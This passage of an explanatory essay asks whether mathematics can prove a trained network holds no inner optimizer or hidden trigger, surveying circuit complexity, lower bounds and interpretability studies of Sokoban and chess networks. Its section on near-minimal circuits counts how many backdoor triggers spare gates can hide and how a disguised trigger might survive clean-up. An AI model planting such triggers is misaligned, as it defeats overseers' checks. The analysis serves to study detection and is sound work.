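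Randomized reductions avoid this obstacle, because a random table almost certainly needs a large circuit, but they face another. Most known reductions to MCSP would still work if the circuits could use an extra type of gate for an arbitrary function. In 2016, Hirahara and Osamu Watanabe showed that a simple randomized reduction with this property would make the polynomial hierarchy collapse to one of its lower levels, which most researchers think very unlikely. Hirahara's later reduction suggests that the partial version doesn't face this second obstacle.

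In the interpreter example, anyone who finds a smallest circuit can read a smallest team from the wires it uses, and anyone with a smallest team can build a smallest circuit. A reduction that translates evidence in both directions is called a Levin reduction. *Gap MCSP is not (Levin) NP-complete in Obfustopia* (Mazor and Pass, 2024) shows that, under cryptographic assumptions, no Levin reduction can prove NP-completeness for versions of MCSP where the task is only to tell whether the smallest circuit is small or much larger.

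Other reductions may still succeed. Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets (2026) study a version in which the input describes the truth table implicitly instead of writing it out. They assume that secure obfuscators exist and that no system for proving logical formulas is close to optimal. Under these assumptions, this version is NP-hard, but its hardness cannot be proved with a Levin reduction.

Ilango (2023), in *SAT Reduces to the Minimum Circuit Size Problem with a Random Oracle*, gives a different kind of evidence by reducing SAT to MCSP for circuits that can also look up values of a random function. This supports the view that MCSP is NP-complete, but real circuits don't have access to such a function. Some researchers have suggested that MCSP may be neither in P nor NP-complete.

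### Results that relied on the exponential-time hypothesis

Several researchers aimed for something weaker than NP-hardness, showing that a problem has no quick algorithm if the exponential-time hypothesis is true. The hypothesis is widely believed but unproven, so these theorems give only conditional evidence of hardness.

Rahul Ilango used the hypothesis to prove hardness for Partial MCSP with a truth table in 2020 and for the formula version of MCSP in 2021. Hirahara's theorem doesn't rely on the hypothesis, so it still supports the hardness of Partial MCSP, but it doesn't replace the result on formulas. A 2024 theorem by Ludmila Glinskih and Artur Riazanov about branching programs, which compute by following a path of yes-or-no tests, also relies on the hypothesis and so no longer supports hardness.

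The refutation also undercut a plan to prove MCSP itself hard under the exponential-time hypothesis. Ilango's proof for the partial version starts with the known smallest circuits for OR and uses the problem of finding how few gates must be added to handle more inputs. *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME* (Carmosino, Dang and Jackman, 2026) explains that this approach doesn't carry over to full truth tables because the extension problem for OR is easy there. It shows that the problem is easy for XOR too, and suggests trying multiplexers, circuits that use some inputs to select one of the others. A hardness proof of this kind would now mean little unless it also worked under a weaker assumption.

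Cavalar and colleagues published their results on circuits without NOT gates three months before the refutation. The task is to tell, given a list of examples, whether some formula of n gates fits them or no circuit of n^c gates does, where c can be any fixed number above 1. They proved that if the hypothesis also holds for randomized algorithms, this task takes more than polynomial time.

Most of this result would still hold under a weaker assumption. Brunner and colleagues prove that the Satisfiability Hypothesis is equivalent to the same claim about 3-SAT with the number of variables, n, replacing the formula's length. Cavalar and colleagues' method turns a formula with n variables into a task of about N = 2^√n bits. If 3-SAT takes at least 2^(n^0.99) steps, even for randomized algorithms, the task takes about N^((log N)^0.98) steps, which still exceeds every fixed power of N. Ilango's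 proof for Partial MCSP is harder to adapt because its reduction takes exponential time, and under the weaker assumption, solving the formula directly might be faster than running the reduction.

### Proving that a circuit is smallest

If a circuit of s gates computes a function, the function's smallest circuit has at most s gates. Certifying that this circuit is the smallest requires showing that every smaller circuit fails, and no known kind of evidence for this is always short. For programs, Chaitin's theorem rules out such proofs altogether when the shortest program is long enough. For a smallest circuit, a proof always exists, because one can list every smaller circuit with an input on which it gives the wrong output. For a 100-gate circuit on 20 inputs, the list could have 2¹⁶⁶² entries.

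Some more sophisticated proof methods face the same difficulty. In 2023, Per Austrin and Kilian Risse (their paper is also in ECCC's list) studied sum-of-squares proofs, which show that a set of polynomial equations has no solution. These proofs take far more computation to find as the degree of their polynomials rises. For every function, a sum-of-squares proof that no circuit of s gates computes the function must have a degree of nearly s, once s is larger than some fixed power of the number of inputs. Other proof systems might do better.

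Ilango and colleagues show that finding a smallest circuit for a list of examples isn't much harder than determining its size. An algorithm that outputs only yes or no for Partial MCSP can be used to construct such a circuit. Whether the same is true of MCSP is an open question.

Partial MCSP is NP-hard, so a quick algorithm that solved every instance of it would also solve 3-SAT. Anyone who could always find the smallest circuit quickly could therefore also quickly check any circuit, including that one, for bad behaviour that is quick to recognize.

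Being able to find or certify a smallest circuit would not settle whether smallest circuits are safe in general, and being unable to do so doesn't suggest that they are dangerous. In the interpreter example, a smallest circuit may be very hard to find, yet one of them is always a plain OR of a few wires, with nothing in it that searches or plans. For the agent that should approach red doors, anyone can find the smallest circuits by hand, but each of them is wrong on an input outside the specification. The difficulty of finding smallest circuits does limit the use of a safety theorem about them, because engineers could not obtain the circuits it covers.

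### How much a near miss allows

Engineers might settle for a circuit that is almost the smallest. Suppose the smallest circuit for a specification has a million gates, and a method guarantees a result within 1 per cent of that size. The result may then have up to 10,000 spare gates.

A trigger that responds to a 100-bit pattern needs only 102 gates. Each further pattern takes another 99 gates to detect and one to combine with the others. The spare gates are therefore enough for 99 patterns, and a random input matches a given pattern about once in 10³⁰ tries.

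The method would have to come within 101 gates of the minimum, or about 0.01 per cent, to rule out one such trigger by size alone. Shorter patterns need fewer gates. If an input wire is zero in every training example, three gates are enough to flip the output whenever that wire carries a one, so the method would have to come within two gates of the minimum. The problem gets worse as circuits grow, because a 1 per cent margin on a billion gates allows ten million extra gates, while the trigger still takes 102.

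Even the 1 per cent guarantee is optimistic, because if pseudorandom functions exist, no efficient method can estimate the smallest circuit's size to within a factor of 50 in every case. A method might still do well on the circuits engineers care about, but without a matching lower bound nobody would know how close its results were to the smallest possible size.

A circuit slightly larger than the smallest is good enough for ordinary accuracy. Goldberg and colleagues describe the principle that a short rule fitting the data is unlikely to do badly on new data. The standard bound on the rule's error rate is its length in bits times 0.69, divided by the number of random examples. A million-gate circuit with 100 inputs takes about 43 million bits to describe. If it fits ten billion examples, it almost certainly gives wrong answers on less than 0.297 per cent of new inputs from the same source.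 Adding 1 per cent more gates raises this limit only to 0.300 per cent. But a circuit with all 99 triggers would easily meet the limit, because it applies to average error and the triggers almost never occur by chance.

Spare gates make a trigger possible, but they may instead do nothing or repeat work done elsewhere. Engineers can remove many of them without finding the smallest circuit. They first run the circuit on the examples, which takes 10¹² gate evaluations for a million gates and a million examples and is practical on an ordinary computer. They can then apply the deletion argument, removing gates whose output is constant or matches another gate's on every example. Repeating this until no such gates remain removes any plain trigger.

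A disguised trigger could survive this clean-up if each of its gates changed during training and none duplicated another, as might happen in a scrambled circuit. The disguise would take extra gates, so how much slack is safe after the clean-up depends on the fewest gates a disguise can use.

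## Whether a circuit can be too small for search

Another way to prove that a model contains no inner optimizer is to show that it has too few gates for one. A lower bound is a theorem that no circuit below a certain size or depth can do a given task. If every circuit that plans well has more than a million gates, a circuit with half a million does not plan well. This argument doesn't require reading the circuit's wiring or knowing whether it is the smallest of its kind, so it would work even on scrambled circuits. But it needs a strong lower bound, and simple kinds of search take very few gates.

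### The cost of a simple search

Suppose a circuit has to choose the best of 16 options, each with an 8-bit score. It can do this with a knockout tournament of 15 matches. Finding the higher of two scores takes 29 gates, one for the lowest bits and four for each of the seven other bit positions. Choosing which option's 8-bit score and 4-bit ID number to pass on takes another 36 gates, three for each of the 12 bits. Each match therefore takes 65 gates, and the tournament takes 975.

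A lower bound on circuit size for this task is easy to prove. The result can depend on any of the 128 score bits, and combining 128 wires takes at least 127 two-input gates. This proves that a circuit of 100 gates cannot make the choice, but it does not rule out search in a model of a million gates, which has room for a thousand such tournaments.

An informative bound would have to limit how small a circuit for capable planning can be, and counting the possible plans does not provide such a bound. On a ten-by-ten grid, an agent has 4¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 moves, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. But a circuit can compute whether the agent can reach a door without trying any of them. At each step, it marks an open square as reachable if that square or one of its four neighbours was already reachable. This takes five gates per square, so 99 steps over 100 squares take 49,500 gates. A lower bound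 has to rule out every such shortcut, including those nobody has thought of.

Lower bounds also limit which tasks a circuit can perform, not which methods it can use. To use one here, we would have to name a problem that any sufficiently capable planner could solve, then prove that small circuits can't solve it. Even then, most lower bounds show only that every small circuit gets at least one input wrong, so a small circuit might still contain a planner that succeeds on 99 per cent of inputs.

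### Bounds for unrestricted circuits

Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that almost every function of n inputs needs on the order of 2ⁿ/n gates. His counting argument doesn't identify any of these functions, so it doesn't show that a particular planning problem needs that many. For particular functions in NP, Carmosino and colleagues give the highest proven lower bound as about 5n gates, counting only AND and OR gates. If a circuit may use every type of two-input gate, the highest is about 3.1n, which Jiatu Li and Tianqi Yang proved in 2022.

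These proofs use a method called gate elimination. For example, the parity function, or XOR, outputs one when an odd number of its n inputs are one. Fixing one input leaves the same function on n − 1 inputs, possibly negated. Claus-Peter Schnorr showed that any circuit for parity has an input that can be fixed so that at least three gates become unnecessary. Repeating this until one input is left removes at least 3(n − 1) gates, so the original circuit must have at least that many. This bound is exact, because the trigger circuit's three-gate method for flipping a bit computes the XOR of two bits, and n − 1 copies of it compute the parity of n bits.

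For most functions, the argument is much harder and the result less exact. Carmosino and colleagues note that gate elimination seems unlikely to give bounds above 11n for wide classes of functions. A bound of 5n cannot exclude planning from any circuit with more than five gates per input bit. Until November 2026, nobody had proved that even one problem in NP needs circuits whose size grows faster than linearly with the length of the input.

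An unreleased OpenAI model ruled this out while proving a result about matrix multiplication. Its paper shows that the number of operations needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows as n to the power of exactly 9/4, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The proof uses networks that test whether all the words in a list are different, a problem called element distinctness. If matrices could be multiplied faster, these networks could be compressed repeatedly until they were smaller than a separate lower bound allows.

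That separate bound also applies to Boolean circuits. According to Faisal's *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (2026), OpenAI had not pointed this out, and two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed it when they read the paper. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) supplies the missing step, a computer-checked proof that a circuit with n inputs and s gates can be converted into a network with at most n + 3s + 2 nodes.

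The theorem covers lists of 2^w words with 2w bits each. If n is the total number of bits and w is large enough, a circuit for element distinctness needs more than n(w^η − 3)/4 gates, where η is some constant above zero. The number of gates per input bit therefore grows without limit as w increases, so this easy problem has no circuits of size proportional to n.

The proof gives no value for η and no minimum size for w. If η were 1, the formula would give 4.25 gates per bit for a list of about a million 40-bit words, which is below the older record for other functions. If η were 0.1, the formula would stay below zero until the list had more than 2⁵⁹⁰⁴⁹ words. The true requirement is also modest, since a circuit with on the order of n log n gates can sort the list and compare neighbours. The theorem is a major advance for complexity theory, but it does not rule out planning in any circuit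 someone might build.

### Natural proofs

In the 1990s, Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found a reason why strong lower bounds are so hard to prove. *The Switching Lemma shows what the Switching Lemma cannot prove* (Loff, Sherif and colleagues, 2026) describes the pattern they saw in the proofs known at the time. To show that a function F is hard, each proof uses a property of truth tables that F has and no function with a small circuit has. A noticeable share of all functions also have this property, and an algorithm can check for it quickly, given the whole truth table. Razborov and Rudich called such proofs natural.

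The check in a natural proof can also be used to break codes. Suppose one random truth table in a thousand has the property. About ten of 10,000 random tables will then pass the check, but no tables from pseudorandom functions with small circuits will. The check would break those functions by telling them from random ones, much as a fast algorithm for MCSP would. If secure pseudorandom functions exist, no natural proof can show that F needs more gates than they do.

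Most cryptographers believe that such functions exist, so the belief that some problems are very hard is a reason to expect that this style of proof can't show that they are. Strong lower bounds may still be true, and the barrier does not apply to every method of proving them. Diagonalization, which Turing used for the halting problem, constructs a particular function that differs from every fast algorithm on at least one input, so it doesn't rely on a property that many random functions share.

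The barrier may begin only slightly above the new bound for element distinctness. Loff and colleagues cite a result by Ran Raz about linear functions, where each output is the XOR of some of the inputs. Under strong but reasonable cryptographic assumptions, natural proofs can't establish a lower bound on circuit size for these functions that grows faster than n times every fixed power of log n.

### Circuits with few layers

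Much stronger bounds exist for circuits with a fixed number of layers, even if each AND or OR gate can take any number of inputs. Johan Håstad proved that such a circuit with d layers needs 2^(Ω(n^(1/(d−1)))) gates to compute the parity of n bits, where Ω hides a constant factor in the exponent.

His main tool, the switching lemma, removes layers one at a time. If we fix most of the inputs at random, an OR of small ANDs usually becomes simple enough to rewrite as an AND of small ORs. The new top gate is the same type as the gates in the layer above, so the two layers merge. After enough rounds, so little of the circuit is left that its output no longer depends on all the remaining inputs. Parity still does, so the circuit was not computing parity.

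This bound applies to a kind of planning. Suppose a maze has an upper and a lower corridor that pass through n sections, and an input bit for each section determines whether the corridors run straight on or swap places. Someone who enters at the top can leave at the top exactly when the number of swaps is even. A circuit that solves every maze of this length therefore computes parity, so it needs at least as many gates as parity does. Small circuits with few layers also do barely better than guessing at parity on random inputs, so they would fail on about half of these mazes.

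A proof of absence needs this sort of theorem, but the theorem weakens quickly as layers are added. If the hidden constant is one, the formula for 10,000 sections gives about 2¹⁰⁰ gates with three layers and about seven gates with ten. Circuits with few layers can also still do simpler searches. Six layers are enough to choose the best of 16 options, by comparing all 120 pairs at once and finding the option that wins all its comparisons.

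Improving the bound is hard here too, but the obstacle doesn't depend on cryptography. Loff and colleagues consider natural proofs whose check is a circuit with a fixed number of layers, which covers the switching lemma and most other known methods. For circuits of 20 layers, Håstad's bound has n^(1/19) in the exponent, and they prove that no such method can reach n^(7/15). Their proof uses the switching lemma to build pseudorandom functions that defeat these methods. For three layers, where Håstad's exponent is the square root of n, *OpenAI Math Collection* lists a result that exceeds it.

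### Transformers

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, also has a fixed number of layers, but its layers can do more than AND and OR. At each position in a text, a layer takes a weighted average of information from other positions, which makes counting easy. The closest type of circuit is a threshold circuit, in which a gate can output one when more than half of its inputs are one. Threshold circuits can compute parity with few gates and layers, so Håstad's bound doesn't apply to them.

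William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers can simulate any fixed-depth transformer, using a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the length of the text. They assume that each number inside the transformer has at most a constant times log n bits for a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words). That is enough to count the tokens or give the position of one. With unlimited precision, a single number could encode the whole text, and the simulation would fail.

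The theorem also involves uniformity, meaning that one simple procedure can write out the circuit for every text length. A transformer that uses the same weights at all lengths meets this condition. If engineers could choose new weights for each length, the simulation would still work, but the circuits for different lengths might have nothing in common.

To find something that transformers can't do, we need a problem that is too hard for threshold circuits. A standard candidate is following a path through a maze with five corridors, where each section can rearrange the corridors in any order. Most researchers believe that threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many gates can't do this for every such maze, but no one has proved it. Natural proofs are unlikely to help because, as Loff and colleagues note, researchers believe that these circuits can compute pseudorandom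 functions.

Even proving the conjectured limit would reveal little about a transformer of a given size, because the limit applies only if mazes keep getting longer while the number of layers stays the same. A network can halve the length of a maze by replacing each pair of neighbouring sections with a single section that has the same effect. If each layer does this once, 20 layers are enough for a maze of 1,048,576 sections.

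Letting a model write intermediate steps removes the limit. After each section, the model can write down which corridor it is in, then read this back to work out the next one. Each step is a simple lookup, however long the maze. The layers run again for every token, so a model with 50 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can run up to 50,000 layers in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2024 that transformers that write a polynomial number of steps can solve exactly the problems in P. If the conjecture about threshold circuits is right, a fixed-depth transformer needs written steps to solve long enough mazes of this kind, but it can still plan by using them.

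### What VP ≠ VNP adds

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in the 1970s about circuits that add and multiply numbers instead of combining bits. The conjecture compares two functions of a square matrix, the determinant and the permanent. The permanent is the determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus. For a two-by-two matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc.

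The determinant has algebraic circuits of polynomial size, but the permanent does not. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives Anthropic's lower bound for the permanent of an n-by-n matrix as 2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) gates. According to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), OpenAI's exponent is 5/4 instead of 4/3, and the best known circuits for the permanent have about 2ⁿ gates. If the hidden constant is one, Anthropic's bound for a matrix with 1,024 rows is about three million gates, only three times the number of entries in the matrix.

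The theorem has no direct consequence for Boolean circuits, which may be much more powerful. An algebraic circuit has to build the permanent as a formula and can't use the individual bits of a number. The theorem also doesn't cover arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0, the kind closest to Boolean circuits, where XOR is addition and AND is multiplication. Adding and subtracting are the same in this arithmetic, so the permanent equals the determinant, which is easy to compute.

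Lance Fortnow points out another difference between Boolean and algebraic circuits. Deciding whether a Boolean circuit ever outputs one is NP-complete, even if the circuit has only two layers. But one can test whether an algebraic circuit of the kind in Valiant's conjecture computes anything other than zero by evaluating it at random numbers, because a nonzero polynomial of moderate degree is rarely zero at a random point. Bad behaviour in such a circuit therefore can't be limited to rare inputs, as it can in a Boolean circuit.

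### How close a proof of P ≠ NP may be

P versus NP is still open, and experts disagree about how soon it will be settled. Fortnow, in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026), judged that none of the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October brought an answer closer. After the November results, Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". He had not expected a lower bound above 2 for the matrix multiplication exponent to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

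In December, Fortnow explained on Computational Complexity why he still disagreed. His example was Clique, the problem of finding, say, 300 people on Facebook who are all friends with each other. A proof that P ≠ NP would have to show that no efficient algorithm can solve such a problem, including a neural network with any possible set of weights. A proof that no small model can plan well would likewise have to rule out every possible set of weights. A commenter replied that mathematicians eventually found a proof of the best way to pack spheres, though it also had to cover every possible arrangement.

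Aaronson's view rests mainly on the pace of recent results, and Fortnow's on the lack of a method that works for general computation. Both wrote before New Scientist reported the bound for element distinctness on 4 December, which does apply to general Boolean circuits. Faisal reports that Zamir illustrated the bound's importance by saying that odds of 1 per cent for settling P versus NP might now be 5 per cent.

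A proof of P ≠ NP would not show that a particular model is too small to plan. It would rule out a single fast program that solves NP-complete problems at all input lengths, but not necessarily a small circuit for each length. A proof that NP-complete problems need circuits of more than polynomial size would rule out those small circuits too, but it might not give a minimum number of gates for a given input length, and it would allow small circuits that are right on most inputs.

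Numerical lower bounds exist for much harder problems. In a 2002 paper, Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer proved that a circuit needs at least 10¹²⁵ gates to decide the truth of every formula of up to 610 symbols in a certain logical language about sets of whole numbers. No physical machine could decide all of these formulas, but people can plan without that ability, and a model could too.

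## What small trained networks contain and what has been proved about them

No known lower bound rules out planning in a small model, so researchers have to look inside small models to find out whether they plan. They have done this most thoroughly with networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make a level impossible to finish.

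### A network that plans its pushes

The best-studied Sokoban network, DRC(3,3), has 1.29 million parameters. It runs three layers three times before each move and carries its internal values over to the next move. Its training gives it no planning procedure and no model of the game. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a version, described in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, that earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it puts on a target, and loses 0.1 for every step.

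Arthur Guez and colleagues, who designed the network in 2019, suspected that it plans, because it performs better when it can do more computation before it acts. Making it stand still for the first six steps of each level raises its success rate by 4.7 per cent. This only suggests planning, since a collection of rules of thumb might also benefit from extra computation.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the plan itself by training probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal values. Each probe took the 32 values that one layer holds for one square and predicted in which direction, if any, a box would next leave that square. These probes had only 160 parameters each but did far better than similar probes that read the board directly. Together, the predictions from the network's values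 for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

A probe may find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited the plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then changed the network's internal values to encode the long route. When they edited the agent's own path, the agent took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer. Random edits of similar strength worked about 30 per cent of the time, with wide variation. Edits to reroute a box worked less often, in 56 per cent of cases in the first layer and 81 per cent in the third, where random edits worked in only 4 per cent.

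Taufeeque and colleagues used harder levels and found that a probe could predict the direction of pushes up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Their edits changed a box's direction as intended 49 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 82.5 per cent when they counted an edit as successful if it could produce at least one of the alternative directions.

### Whether the network searches

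Storing a plan is different from searching for one, and an inner optimizer has to search, meaning that it compares options by how well they score on an objective. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search in much the same way and concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't do it. They found no evidence that it stores a value for each competing plan, and extra thinking time didn't help most on the levels where A*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine the most positions.

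Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues reached a different answer in their next study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), which traced how the network's weights build a plan. The network has 96 channels, each holding one value for every square of the board. In many of them, a high value means a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction.

The network extends short pieces of path square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. This resembles the small circuit that computes whether an agent can reach a door by marking more squares as reachable at each step. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it, so that another route can replace it. If two routes leave a square in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains. Cutting the connections between two such directions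 left both routes active.

They also tested which channels matter by erasing what each had stored from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 channels that hold paths lowered the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, and erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3 per cent, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agent-like inner optimizers exist and that this network is one. That conclusion is reasonable if half-built routes count as options and a route's strength counts as its score. A stricter reader could object that the network never scores complete plans. It doesn't represent the length of a route, and takes shorter routes only because their two ends meet sooner. The researchers exploited this to make it choose the longer of two routes. The scores inside the network therefore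 leave out the penalty of 0.1 per step in its training reward, so the two objectives do differ, though harmlessly.

Whatever we call this network, it has 1.29 million parameters, so no theorem can show that planning at this level takes more. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man, and *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026) reports implicit planning in networks that forage in a simulated world.

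### Look-ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a hand-coded search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network has 109 million parameters and chooses a move in a single pass through 15 layers. The study used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. In one, White gives up a knight, Black has to take it, and White's rook then delivers checkmate.

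For each puzzle, the researchers made a slightly altered board on which the network no longer favoured the right move. They then copied the network's internal values for one square from the altered board into its computation for the original. Doing this in one of the middle layers for the square where White's second move would land would typically cut a 50 per cent probability of the right first move to 13 per cent. Apart from the square White moves to first and the one that was altered, the most influential other square would cut it only to about 37 per cent. A simple probe also predicted White's second move from the network's internal values with 92 per cent accuracy.

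This shows that the network looks ahead along one line of play, but not that it compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined 609 positions with two roughly equal lines. Disrupting the network's values for the first move of one line made it more likely to choose the other. Disrupting only the values for the later move often had the same effect, as one would expect if the network weighs alternatives. Cruz also found weak traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves, but could not determine whether the network plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching.

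The distinction is especially hard to draw for Leela because its network is trained to reproduce the results of a search. During training, the hand-coded search explores possible continuations, and the network learns to predict how often the search will visit each move. Abram Demski and Vanessa Kosoy disagreed about whether the smallest circuit for such a task would run the search or store a compressed version of its answers, and the chess experiments don't show which of these Leela's network does.

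A later study, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), shows that finding an algorithm inside a network isn't enough to predict what the network will do. The researchers read off the move that Leela would choose if it stopped at each layer, and collected 8,648 puzzles in which the right move ranked first in some middle layer but not in the final output. Look-ahead works normally in these puzzles, but later layers increasingly favour safe play, and in 68 per cent of the puzzles a quiet move replaces the winning one. When the researchers weakened the network's response to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles.

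When Leela finds the right move and then gives a worse one, nothing suggests that it does so for a purpose, such as deception. Cautious play usually works in the games it learned from, and the habit carries over to puzzles where it doesn't. Training didn't reward the mistake either. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on these puzzles, it put an average of 93 per cent of its weight on the right move.

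### Transformers that fit a line

Some transformers appear to run a learning algorithm on their input. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues argued in 2023 that transformers can perform linear regression on examples in their input text, and that they therefore contain an inner optimizer whose objective is to reduce the regression error.

A small calculation shows how one layer could do this. Suppose the input contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the task is to predict the partner of 3. The model needs a slope w that turns the first number of each pair into the second when multiplied by it. If w starts at zero, one step of gradient descent on the squared error sets it to the step size times (1 × 2 + 2 × 4), or 10 times the step size. With a step size of 0.2, w is 2 and the prediction is 6. The same prediction can be written as 0.2 × (2 × (1 × 3) + 4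 × (2 × 3)), which weights each known answer, 2 or 4, by the product of its partner and the new input. A simple attention layer computes sums of this form, so it can take the step without storing w.

This supports part of Evan Hubinger's argument about smallest circuits, which depends on a model that trains another model as it runs. But the inner model here is a straight line, and the procedure improves a single estimate without choosing among policies. A straight line has no goals that could make it behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. Taufeeque and colleagues likewise don't count this procedure as agentic behaviour, and they consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents optimize a goal internally.

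The Sokoban network provides the best evidence of a search over options, and the chess network provides weaker evidence. The regression example involves optimization but no choice between plans. None of these studies shows deception, which requires a different goal as well as the ability to plan.

### Proofs about networks with one layer

Experiments like these test only a sample of inputs. Proofs that cover every input exist only for much smaller networks. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has one layer and, by the dimensions they give, 8,320 parameters. There are only 16,777,216 possible inputs, so running a network on all of them proves how accurate it is.

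To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues first worked out how the networks do the task. The layer gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. Even if the input is 40 and three 39s, the 40 gets about 53 per cent of the attention. The network then copies the numbers to its output in proportion to their shares of attention, so its answer is the largest number.

A proof can use this structure to skip most inputs. The second proof in the table checks only inputs with at most three different numbers and makes worst-case assumptions about the other inputs. The last two proofs avoid even these checks by using more of the mechanism.

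| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Use more of the mechanism | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without one technique for bounding errors | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. The third takes only 16 times less than the second, but its guarantee is 25 points weaker still. The cause is what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors, small irregularities in the weights that look like noise. In practice these stay small, but a proof that doesn't account for them has to assume they combine in the worst possible way. This problem gets worse as a network gains parts.

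*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs for judging explanations of networks, because a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound. The proofs are less useful for finding triggers, because an accuracy of 95.31 per cent allows wrong answers on about 787,000 inputs, and a trigger that responds to one particular sequence of four numbers needs only one. Running the network on every input would find that trigger, but this is practical only for short inputs.

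### Networks with a few hundred parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has tried to explain even smaller networks completely. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters. Its researchers have focused most on a family of models that read a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

The smallest network discussed there has ten parameters. It reads two numbers one after the other and has two internal units, each of which outputs zero whenever its result would be negative. In a version the researchers built by hand, with every weight equal to 1 or −1, the first unit ends up holding the second number minus the first if that is positive, and zero otherwise. The other unit does the same for the first number minus the second. Whichever unit is above zero shows which number is smaller, so this short argument proves the network right for all of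 the infinitely many pairs of unequal numbers.

The trained version has slightly different weights. From those weights alone, the researchers calculated that it gets about one in 13,000 pairs wrong, which closely matches its measured error rate. They also believe they more or less understand a 32-parameter network that handles three numbers with 98.5 per cent accuracy.

The next network ARC worked on seriously has 432 parameters and handles ten numbers with 95.3 per cent accuracy. ARC has not yet managed to explain it fully. They worked out what five of its 16 units do. One, for example, tracks the largest number before the latest one. But most of the other 11 are densely connected, and the errors in the approximate explanation grow as it covers more complex units. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as well as random testing does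 with the same amount of computation. In an August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described that target as surprisingly difficult.

The Sokoban network is about 3,000 times larger than this one. Taufeeque and colleagues could explain a lot about it because they set a lower standard. They describe how plans form, but they could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels, and they don't derive the solve rate from the weights. A proof that the network contains no second, hidden planner would have to account for those 21 channels too.

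A theorem can also show that a network must contain something. *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (Nayebi, 2026) describes a 2025 result of this kind by Jonathan Richens and colleagues. It applies to agents that can observe their whole environment and always act the same way in the same situation. If such an agent does well enough at every goal in a sufficiently rich family of multi-step tasks, it must contain a world model, which is a good estimate of how likely each action is to lead to each outcome.

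The agent's choices can reveal these estimates. Suppose it can aim for a door to open at most 30 times in 100 tries, or for it to open more often than that, and it reliably picks the likelier goal. Repeating the choice with other numbers in place of 30 shows roughly what probability the agent assigns to the door opening. The theorem makes it less plausible that a broadly capable model will be just a collection of reflexes, but a model can have a world model without having a search or a hidden goal.

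### Proofs about ordinary software

Proofs about programs written by people have advanced much further. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with its partner Theorem, announced on 22 October. Anthropic's model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found. Earlier work of this kind was very slow, and verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

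One of the new proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such proofs, because each one concerns a single program.

The project depended on properties that people could state exactly, such as the absence of memory errors. "Contains no inner optimizer" has no such definition. The libraries also have a readable structure that a proof can follow step by step, whereas nobody designed the weights of a trained network. AI systems that write proofs easily could help with this second problem if researchers can explain a network well enough to say what to prove. They don't solve the problem of definition, because a valid proof that used the wrong definition wouldn't show that the network has no inner optimizer.

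### What training selects for

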